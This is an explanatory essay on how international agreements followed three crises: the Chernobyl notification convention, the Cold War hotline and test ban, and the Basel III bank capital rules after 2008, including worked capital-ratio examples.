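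The mandatory part still went further than earlier treaties. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on warships and at other military plants. The Swiss expert said no earlier multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities.

### Reasons for the speed

The clearest difference between 1979 and 1986 is that fallout crossed borders in 1986. Dozens of governments had to deal with contaminated food and frightened voters, and a treaty that few states had wanted in 1981 became urgent. But the fallout did not produce agreement on other subjects. West European governments estimated their economic losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, saying that the restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for deciding liability. Austria's foreign minister asked the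 special session for common safety standards, inspections and rules on compensation. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) instead reaffirmed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear facilities.

Notification and assistance were the subjects that already had draft texts. They were also the cheapest, since a warning costs little and neither convention required any state to alter a reactor. Experts from Belgium, Brazil and the United States welcomed the fact that the conventions would need no extra money. One episode cannot show how much of the speed came from low cost and how much from preparation.

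The record of the final session offers some evidence that preparation helped. Indonesia's expert remarked that such instruments usually take considerable time to draft. Speakers said little about contact points or the list of information, which the guidelines had largely settled, and a great deal about weapons, which the guidelines had left out. The head start was only partial, however, because delegates still objected to the terms for helpers, which had also been in the guidelines.

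The Option Space gives much of the credit to the IAEA. It argues that a conference called by the West might not have attracted the Soviet Union, that the OECD, a group of mostly Western economies, excluded it, and that the UN General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise. The IAEA had members from both blocs and a staff who knew both reactors and treaty law. A new forum would probably have taken years to set up. The agency had the same advantages in 1979, so they can explain why the response was fast but not what prompted it.

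The Soviet Union, as the accused state, had reason to resist new duties, but its expert told the August meeting that the conventions were first steps towards the system Gorbachev had proposed. The conventions gave Moscow a way to show good faith without paying anyone or admitting a breach. Other governments with nuclear plants wanted to reassure their voters. Italy's expert said that his country would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. The IAEA recorded one delegate at the special session saying that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake.

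### What the notification convention requires

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) requires a state that has an accident to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every state that is or may be affected. The state must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly supply the available details that would help others limit the harm, such as the weather forecast and the size and composition of the release, and update them as the emergency develops. It must also answer requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable. The IAEA passes the warning on to its members and to the parties.

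These duties begin only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention does not define that phrase. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the radiation is significant and whether it could reach another state. The Swiss expert added that after Chernobyl European countries had applied the same international principles in very different ways, so he wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define the term. Portugal, Canada and Austria also asked for a clearer definition.

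Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a better test, which would also have required a state to report an accident if it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts objected that this went beyond the Board's mandate, which covered accidents that could have effects across borders. In August, Italy refused to join the consensus on this article. In September it signed subject to ratification and repeated its concern, according to the IAEA's record of the closing meeting.

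Chernobyl shows why the proposal mattered. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet delegation, said the authorities had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the convention might have made no difference, because officials who expect the radiation to stay inside their borders can conclude they have nothing to report. But the authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. Under the Austrian, Italian and Swiss text, that evacuation would have obliged them to warn other countries.

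The convention's enforcement is weak, with no inspections or penalties. If two parties disagree about what it requires, they first negotiate, and after a year either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. However, any state can opt out of these procedures when it joins. The experts also left out any article on reservations, the statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty. Egypt's expert warned that under general treaty law states could then make any reservation compatible with the convention's purpose, so the parties would need to agree on what that purpose was. Indonesia announced that it would make a reservation on disputes, and France said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their security.

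### The convention in later accidents

The convention has worked best when nobody could have hidden the accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the Japanese authorities informed the IAEA the same day. Later complaints concerned the details, as when South Korea protested that Japan had not told it before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea in April.

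The record is worse for accidents that a government could deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. The amounts were harmless at that distance. France's radiation safety institute placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, and suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible, and no state reported an accident. The French institute estimated that a similar release in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the source. An accident can therefore be serious locally and still fall below the convention's threshold, the case the Swiss expert had wanted to cover.

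In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Rosatom said they had been testing an engine with a radioactive power source, while American officials spoke of a nuclear-powered missile. States have a duty to warn others of reactor accidents, but warning of weapons accidents is voluntary under Article 3, and outsiders could not establish what had exploded. Because little or no radiation was detectable abroad, Russia could also argue that no other state had been at risk.

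Three cases are too few to judge the convention, but they suggest that its weak points are the ones delegates identified in August 1986. They also suggest that foreign monitoring stations remain an important check on governments that don't report accidents, as Forsmark was after Chernobyl.

### The slower subject of reactor safety

States took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on a binding treaty about the safety of reactors themselves. Such a treaty places greater demands on governments because it concerns how they design, regulate and run their plants, and it may require them to spend heavily or shut some down. The IAEA's General Conference supported the idea of a convention only in 1991. By then the fall of communism had drawn attention to the risks of ageing reactors in the former Soviet bloc, as *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) notes.

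Drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994, was slow even though the experts again had prepared material, the IAEA's draft statement of basic safety principles. They held seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, according to the IAEA's account of the conference that adopted the convention. A prepared text evidently does not guarantee speed when the subject is costly and negotiators are not under pressure from a recent disaster.

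The treaty relies on peer pressure rather than compulsory inspections or fines. Each party reports on how it carries out its obligations, and the other parties examine the reports at a review meeting, an arrangement the IAEA described during the drafting. The parties accepted more than they had in 1986, but they were still responsible for judging their own plants.

The Fukushima accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but its immediate result was a non-binding Action Plan rather than stricter rules. The plan, which IAEA members endorsed in September 2011, urged countries to reassess how their plants would withstand extreme natural events and to invite more foreign reviewers. Japan had warned other governments promptly, and the existing conventions already covered notification and assistance, so the remaining work was on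 plant safety, where improvements are expensive.

Switzerland tried to make part of it binding by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. States would have had to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would have guided improvements at existing plants. The United States opposed the amendment. Opponents argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties under two sets of rules. The clause on existing plants might also have led to expensive refits.

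The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident, and could not agree on the amendment. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets out similar aims as principles and leaves the convention's text unchanged.

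## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the first hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. Like the Chernobyl conventions, the agreement drew on earlier drafts. Before the crisis, both governments had proposed better communications between leaders, but only as a small part of general disarmament plans that had little chance of adoption.

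### Proposals before October 1962

In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to the State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Experts discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without reaching a conclusion. That year Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, and Jess Gorkin, editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, suggested to American officials that the American and Soviet leaders have a direct link (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Gorkin published an open letter to both leaders in March 1960 (This Day in Quotes). Later that year he raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both showed interest.

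In April 1961, CIA analysts weighed the idea in *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a draft memorandum for the agency's director. They saw two ways a telephone might prevent an accidental war. If American warning systems picked up ambiguous signs of an attack, the president could tell Khrushchev that American bombers were taking off as a precaution, so both sides could go on alert instead of striking first. If a missile or bomber escaped control, its owner could warn the target. The target would probably believe the warning, because nobody would start a war with a single weapon and announce it.

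The analysts doubted that a telephone would help much in a political crisis. A leader planning a surprise attack would give the same assurances as an innocent one, so the other side would discount them. Each side also gained from keeping the other unsure how far it would go, and a direct line would let one leader demand explanations that the other did not want to give. The analysts expected Khrushchev to like the idea, partly for its prestige, and thought he might use it for leverage in disarmament talks. They expected China, West Germany and France to be suspicious of private dealings between the superpowers.

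Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone link at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but Kennedy did not raise it there. A crisis over Berlin the next month revived the State Department's interest in the idea. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its outline of a disarmament treaty. The Soviet draft of March had no such provision, but in July Moscow added one, together with exchanges of military missions and a ban on joint manoeuvres by two or more states. NATO could hardly have accepted that ban, because its members train together.

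Each government had therefore endorsed the link on paper. But both drafts were for "general and complete disarmament", and the State Department history describes the Soviet measures as "not separable" from the rest of Moscow's programme, so the two sides could not set up the link until they agreed on disarmament.

Kennedy did not seem troubled by the delay. When a reporter asked him on 23 July 1962 whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies, he said no, and that the problem was a difference of viewpoint, not communications, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

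### Messages during the crisis

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop further deliveries of weapons. The confrontation ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The leaders negotiated by letter, and ScienceNordic's *Red, white, and hot telephones* explains that officials had to encode, send, decode, translate and deliver each one. On 26 October, Khrushchev suggested a way out of the crisis in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). A messenger took the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time. The State Department passed the text to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, more than eleven hours later. The following spring, Time magazine put the slowest exchanges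 at seven hours.

On 27 October Khrushchev sent a tougher letter that also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. According to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020), he had it broadcast on Radio Moscow instead of waiting for diplomats to deliver it. Kennedy's advisers now had two contradictory letters and could only guess at what had changed in Moscow. The next day Khrushchev used the radio again to accept Kennedy's terms. Kennedy replied at once, although the official text had not yet reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Broadcasting saved time, but it turned private bargaining into public statements, which leaders find harder to withdraw.

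A direct line could not have removed every danger. American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused to agree. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* argues that only direct communication could have corrected such a mistake after an attack. The line would not have let Khrushchev stop the captain, but he might have used it afterwards to explain that he had not ordered the launch.

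### From a working paper to a working line

On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the crisis ended, the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a paper on reducing the risk of war. The Americans proposed several measures, including a communications link between major capitals, and offered to adopt them together or separately. They saw no need to list every situation in which leaders might use the link, but suggested keeping it for emergencies such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

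Moscow took almost four months to accept the hotline proposal. Its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced the decision on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. Officials there attributed the decision to the crisis, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), which relies on a memoir by Mason Willrich, who drafted the American delegation's instructions.

The two delegations then negotiated in private. Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) says Britain wanted to join as a third partner. But an April 1963 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, said both sides regarded the line as strictly a matter for two nations. The delegations signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, and the White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

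The memorandum made each government responsible for keeping the link running on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. An annex set out the equipment and the division of costs. A telegraph cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The two sides chose teletype, a system for sending typed messages, rather than the telephone because leaders on the phone might speak in anger or rely on a hasty translation.

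The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. Four American teletype machines had gone to the Kremlin and four East German ones to the Pentagon, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. Washington's first message was the "quick brown fox" sentence followed by the numerals, to test the keys. Operators have tested the line every day since, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

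### What made agreement possible between rivals

The December 1962 offer removed the main obstacle by separating the link from the disarmament plan, so Moscow could now accept the link without committing to anything on troops, bases or manoeuvres.

The link was also cheap, since it needed only a few machines and two circuits, and it did not limit either side's weapons or forces. Each leader could benefit from it without trusting the other, because he might one day need to explain his own stray missile or a misunderstood movement of his ships. Neither government had to admit inspectors, since each could check the line by sending a message and waiting for a reply.

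The hotline still carried political risks. The Republican Party's 1964 platform complained that Kennedy had opened a hotline with an enemy before opening one with a friend. Khrushchev risked offending China, whose leaders distrusted his dealings with Washington. But both governments could defend the hotline because its only stated purpose was to prevent an accidental war.

### The test ban that followed

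The next agreement was harder to reach because it restricted weapons testing. Negotiators had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and American officials were working on how to secure Soviet agreement in March 1961, as the Office of the Historian's *List of Documents* shows. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two drafts in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and provided for inspections. The other would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground, so it needed no inspectors. Moscow rejected both. Khrushchev was still writing to Kennedy about a ban on 28 September, less than a month before the crisis.

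After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev resumed talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted teams to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year. The Americans first asked for eight to ten and later for seven. Moscow suspected that the inspectors would spy, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept a treaty with only two or three visits.

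In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set aside the complete ban and returned to the narrower idea. They finished in less than two weeks, and the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. On 10 October the three governments exchanged their ratification documents, and Khrushchev (1963) marked the occasion in a message to Kennedy, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

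The treaty achieved more than the hotline agreement. The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, which reduced the radioactive fallout reaching people far from the test sites. France and China did not sign, and both later carried out atmospheric tests. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where each carried out more explosions after the treaty than it had in total before it. States did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

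The crisis also did not slow the build-up of weapons. *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Vienna Summit (1961)* reports that the American nuclear arsenal grew by half between 1961 and 1964, while the number of intercontinental missiles rose from 63 to 424. Kennedy had ordered much of this growth before the crisis, so the figures don't show that the crisis caused it. The American stockpile continued to grow until 1967, when it passed 31,000 warheads. Estimates put the Soviet stockpile at a little over 3,000 warheads in 1962 and at more than 11,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union had been the weaker side when it backed down, and it spent the rest of the decade catching up.

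### Fear or earlier bargaining

Most accounts attribute the hotline to the fear the crisis caused. Miller writes that leaders on both sides came out of the crisis chastened, and that an idea that had failed since 1958 suddenly became attractive and feasible. Kennedy's view changed between July and December 1962. Leaders treated the near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, which is the interpretation that tends to make people more careful.

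Earlier bargaining may also explain the hotline. Khrushchev had shown interest in a link since 1960, and both governments had included one in their disarmament plans by July 1962. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung account, the wider talks had stalled many times, which gave the two sides a reason to single out a subject they agreed on. On this view, the crisis only brought forward an agreement that was already likely.

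The Berlin crisis of 1961 also frightened both governments and revived interest in a link, but the proposal that followed was part of the disarmament package and produced nothing. The Cuban crisis was more frightening, and the proposal that followed it could be adopted on its own. Because the two crises differed in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

Later hotlines suggest that fear is not always necessary for agreement. Once a working model existed, France agreed on a line with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, both without a comparable crisis. But agreement can be slow even when a hotline seems easy to accept. Miller cites a White House staff paper from March 1971 arguing that China could easily accept one, yet Washington and Beijing did not agree on a hotline until 1998.

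Most likely, earlier bargaining supplied the content of the agreement, and the crisis made both governments willing to sign it without waiting for disarmament. The evidence on the Soviet side is thin, since Washington was guessing at Moscow's motives. The test ban supports this explanation, because even after the crisis the governments could not agree on the number of inspections, and they signed a treaty that required none.

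### How leaders used the line

Accounts differ on when leaders first used the hotline. The Arms Control Association dates the first use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Simon and Simon count its use during the Six-Day War of June 1967 as the first of 11 known uses during the Cold War. In that war Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which had Soviet support.

The hotline went unused during the three weeks of rising tension before the 1967 Six-Day War. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and Kosygin started every exchange except one.

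Some messages did what the line's designers had intended. Soviet newspapers claimed that American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet authorities asked their ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the claim disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats went on denying the claim. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin about it over the hotline. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

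On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned Johnson over the hotline that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, but his written replies contained no threats and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop. The fighting ended that day. Miller notes that Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the messages were not the only cause.

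The hotline's speed also created a problem. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to ask an American official how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the two met for lunch only after the leaders had settled the matter. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have acted without knowing the answer. Simon and Simon therefore consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiating during a crisis.

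Later leaders used the hotline for threats and reassurance. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 to keep up pressure on Moscow. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1984, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Moscow used it to explain a stray missile flying towards Hamburg, almost exactly the case the CIA analysts had imagined in 1961.

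By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were as fast as the hotline, so speed alone cannot explain why leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon (2020) argue that a private message between leaders over the hotline signals a willingness to trust and be trusted for the length of the crisis. Their two cases, the wars of 1967 and 1973, both ended in cooperation, so they cannot show how often the signal fails. The Clingendael paper is more sceptical, arguing that states have increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis.

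### Calls that nobody answered

A hotline agreement does not oblige either side to answer. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering South Korean calls when relations worsened. For example, it stopped in February 2016, when South Korea closed a jointly run industrial park after a North Korean missile test, and did not resume until January 2018.

The United States has had similar trouble with China. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts, who did not answer, although the two countries' presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, which Washington said was spying, after it had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary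 Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

A government may deliberately stay silent because it has not decided on its position or wants its rival to worry about what it will do next. The CIA analysts foresaw this problem when they warned that a direct line would work badly between governments that were bluffing.

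Lines between military units can be easier to keep open because both sides need them for routine work. The United States and Russia set up a line to avoid collisions between their aircraft over Syria, and by 2017 their officers were using it as often as ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites. Early in the war in Ukraine in 2022, the two countries agreed on another dedicated line to prevent escalation, as IST's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) records.

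## Bank rules after 2008 and what happens when fear fades

The bank rules that governments agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis required much bigger changes than a hotline, which costs little and leaves each side's weapons alone. The rules made large banks rely less on borrowed money, a change bank shareholders generally dislike, and any country that applied them more loosely than its rivals could hope to win business for its own banks. In this they resemble the tariff treaties that Downs and colleagues studied. Governments agreed on the core of the rules within two years, but in late 2026 they were still arguing over the last parts.

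### Three summits in ten months

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, both rich and developing, met for the first time. Their finance ministers had been meeting since 1999. The leaders issued the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) in Washington on 15 November, setting out what they saw as the causes of the crisis and attaching an action plan.

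They met again in London on 2 April 2009. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) announced a progress report on each of the plan's 47 actions and an expansion of the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of regulators. The forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), brings together national authorities, the bodies that write financial standards and institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Financial Stability Board (2009) described its task as addressing weaknesses in the financial system and promoting strong regulation, but it can't compel its members to act.

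At the Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 (2009) named itself the "premier forum" for economic cooperation. Its leaders promised that standards for the largest financial firms would reflect the cost of their failure, and that reform would follow "strict and precise timetables".

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Switzerland, worked out the details. Its governing body announced new capital standards on 12 September 2010, and the G20 approved them in Seoul that November. These standards and related rules on borrowing and cash reserves became known as Basel III.

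### How a capital ratio works

A bank funds its lending partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with equity, which is shareholders' money that the bank never has to repay. Losses reduce equity first. When the equity is gone, the bank can't repay everyone it owes.

Regulators compare a bank's equity with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A hypothetical bank might have assets of 1,000.

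| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 700 |

If the bank owes 951 to depositors and other lenders, its equity is 49, and its common equity ratio is

$$\frac{49}{700} = 7\%.$$

Before Basel III the minimum was 2 percent, so the same bank could have operated with equity of 14. Suppose it writes off 15 in business loans. With equity of 14, it would be left with assets of 985 and debts of 986, making it insolvent. With equity of 49, it would still have 34, just under 5 percent of its reduced risk-weighted assets of 685.

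The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) reports an increase in the minimum to 4.5 percent and a new "conservation buffer" of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but the closer it gets to the minimum, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. Each country can add a further buffer of up to 2.5 percent during a lending boom.

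The Committee also tightened the definition of equity. Banks had been able to count as equity items such as tax credits that have value only if the bank makes profits. If 6 of the old bank's 14 were such credits, it had only 8 to absorb losses. Because the risk weights might be wrong, the governors agreed to test a second ratio that ignores them, with a minimum of 3 percent. On that measure, the bank with 14 has 1.4 percent and the bank with 49 has 4.9 percent.

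The rise from 2 to 7 percent overstates the depth of the agreement. The Committee noted that banks had made substantial efforts to raise capital since the crisis began, and that most smaller banks already met the new standard. The agreement still had some depth, because large banks needed a significant amount of extra capital at the end of 2009.

### Institutions left by earlier shocks

Basel III took about two years to negotiate, while its predecessor, Basel II, took more than six. *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012) calls two years extraordinarily brief. The talks went quickly partly because the negotiators already had a committee, a staff and a capital ratio to adjust.

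Earlier shocks had produced those institutions. Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed without delivering the dollars it owed foreign banks. The Committee agreed on its first capital standard in 1988. The G7, a group of rich countries, set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis.

Central banks also had swap lines, which no legislature had to ratify. In a swap line, one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency, and the borrower passes the money to its commercial banks. The US Federal Reserve had started a network of swap lines in 1962, and it opened dollar lines to the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. In October 2008, according to Drezner, the G7 countries and Switzerland agreed on unlimited swaps, and the United States extended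 its lines to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea.

### Who pays when a cross-border bank fails

Governments did not settle who should bear the losses when a bank that operates in several countries fails. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had taken deposits from British and Dutch savers through online accounts called Icesave. After it collapsed in October 2008, Britain and the Netherlands compensated those savers and asked Iceland for the money. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums, and in 2013 the EFTA Court, which hears such cases for Iceland, ruled in the country's favour. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg announced a joint rescue of the bank Fortis in September 2008, but within days the Dutch government bought the bank's Dutch business.

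In 2010 the Basel Committee listed the handling of failing banks among the work still to be done. The FSB later wrote standards meant to make shareholders and certain bondholders take losses before taxpayers do. No treaty divides the remaining losses between countries. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend instead of carrying out the plan regulators had prepared for winding it up. The Swiss state guaranteed part of UBS's possible losses. Compensation after Chernobyl had been left unsettled in much the same way, since any answer would have cost some government money.

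### Drezner, Helleiner and the swap lines

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argues that "the system worked", pointing first to the economy. World industrial output fell faster in the first nine months of the crisis than it had after the crash of 1929, and trade fell more than twice as far. But four years on, output was 10 percent higher than at the start of the recession, whereas four years after the 1929 crash it was at two-thirds of its earlier level.

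He then lists what governments and central banks did. They cut interest rates together, opened the swap lines, tripled the IMF's resources to $750 billion and approved Basel III despite fierce resistance from the banks. They also admitted rising powers, including China, India and Brazil, to the Basel Committee, which grew from 13 members to 27 in 2009.

Drezner also reports that G20 leaders promised not to raise trade barriers, but within six months 17 of the 20 had broken the promise, with a total of 47 measures. He counters that protectionist measures in the first year affected less than 0.8 percent of world trade. He also cites a University of Toronto count in which G20 members' compliance with their main promises rose from 61.5 percent in April 2009 to 77 percent in November 2011. He concedes that the promises may have become easier to keep, an objection Downs and colleagues also raised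 about treaties in general.

Drezner doubts that a shared sense of crisis explains the cooperation, since it did not keep governments cooperating in the early 1930s or after the oil shocks of the 1970s. He tentatively credits American financial power, the many institutions already in place, and agreement among economists that economies should stay open.

*The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), by the Canadian political economist Eric Helleiner, finds that the 2008 crisis changed little about how governments manage global finance. Many people had expected a new "Bretton Woods moment", like the 1944 conference that set up the postwar monetary order. But the dollar kept its dominance, and the new regulation left the market-friendly approach of the years before the crisis largely intact. In a 2015 interview with Good Authority, *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis*, Helleiner says the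 G20 summits did less to contain the crisis than the swap lines from the Federal Reserve, which chose the recipients.

Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*, links the board's creation to an American-led effort to strengthen a system of international standards that had developed before the crisis. He expected the board to struggle to monitor its members and encourage them to comply.

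Drezner and Helleiner mostly agree on the facts but compare 2008 with different periods. Drezner compares it with the 1930s, and even Boston Review, in a review of the book that grew out of his paper, accepts that the world avoided another Great Depression. Helleiner compares it with 1944. They disagree about the swap lines, which Drezner counts as a success of global governance and Helleiner as the act of one powerful central bank.

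Helleiner has the stronger case on the institutions, because almost every body that acted after 2008 was an enlarged version of an older one. Drezner's figures show that the recovery was good, but they can't show how much of it was due to cooperation rather than to each government's own stimulus spending.

### A phase-in of six years

The Basel Committee's governors phased in the higher standards so that banks could build up equity from profits and new shares without cutting their lending. The last column applies the timetable to the invented bank.

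| From 1 January | Minimum | Buffer | Total | Equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 2% | none | 2% | 14 |
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% | 24.5 |
| 2014 | 4% | none | 4% | 28 |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% | 31.5 |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 35.9 |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 40.3 |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 44.6 |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 49 |

A phase-in makes an agreement easier to sign because the early costs are low, but much of the cost then arrives after the fear has faded. The full 7 percent applied only from January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed. Each country also had to write the standards into its own law, which gave opponents a chance to argue against them at every stage.

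The United States made its first big retreat from the post-crisis bank rules before the timetable had ended. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law responding to the crisis, required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve loosened their rules the following year. Supporters argued that medium-sized banks had not caused the crisis. In 2015 Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank in California, had asked Congress to raise the threshold.

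### March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first global shock after the phase-in. Large American banks had raised their common equity from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent by the end of 2019. In March 2020 companies rushed to draw on their credit lines. The banks paid out, and no large bank failed. Regulators lowered some requirements to keep banks lending. The Bank of England, for example, cut the extra buffer it required of banks from 1 percent to zero.

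The capital clearly helped, but nobody can say by how much, because government and central bank support kept banks from facing the losses that the pandemic would otherwise have caused. Governments guaranteed loans and sent money to households and firms, and the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale and reopened swap lines.

The pandemic also raised doubts about whether banks will use their buffers when they need them. After its loss, the invented bank has equity of 34 against risk-weighted assets of 685. The buffer is meant to let it keep lending while it rebuilds its equity over several years. To return to 7 percent at once without new equity, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about 486, which could mean giving up around 200 of its 485 in business loans. The Bank of England acknowledges in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) that several related factors discourage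 banks from using their buffers, and that banks may therefore hold capital well above the requirements, leaving them less room to lend.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Its common equity ratio had been about 12 percent at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Paper losses on the bonds it planned to hold until they matured came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, but the rules let it leave those losses out of its capital ratio. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

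The bank had about $209 billion in assets, which put it below the 2018 threshold for the strictest rules, including the full requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. Supervisors had also noticed problems at the bank but acted slowly, so stricter rules alone might not have saved it.

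Credit Suisse had a capital ratio of about 14 percent at the end of 2022, but customers still left after years of scandals and losses. Capital absorbs losses that regulators have counted, but it helps much less against a run or against losses that the rules leave out.

### The last Basel rules in late 2026

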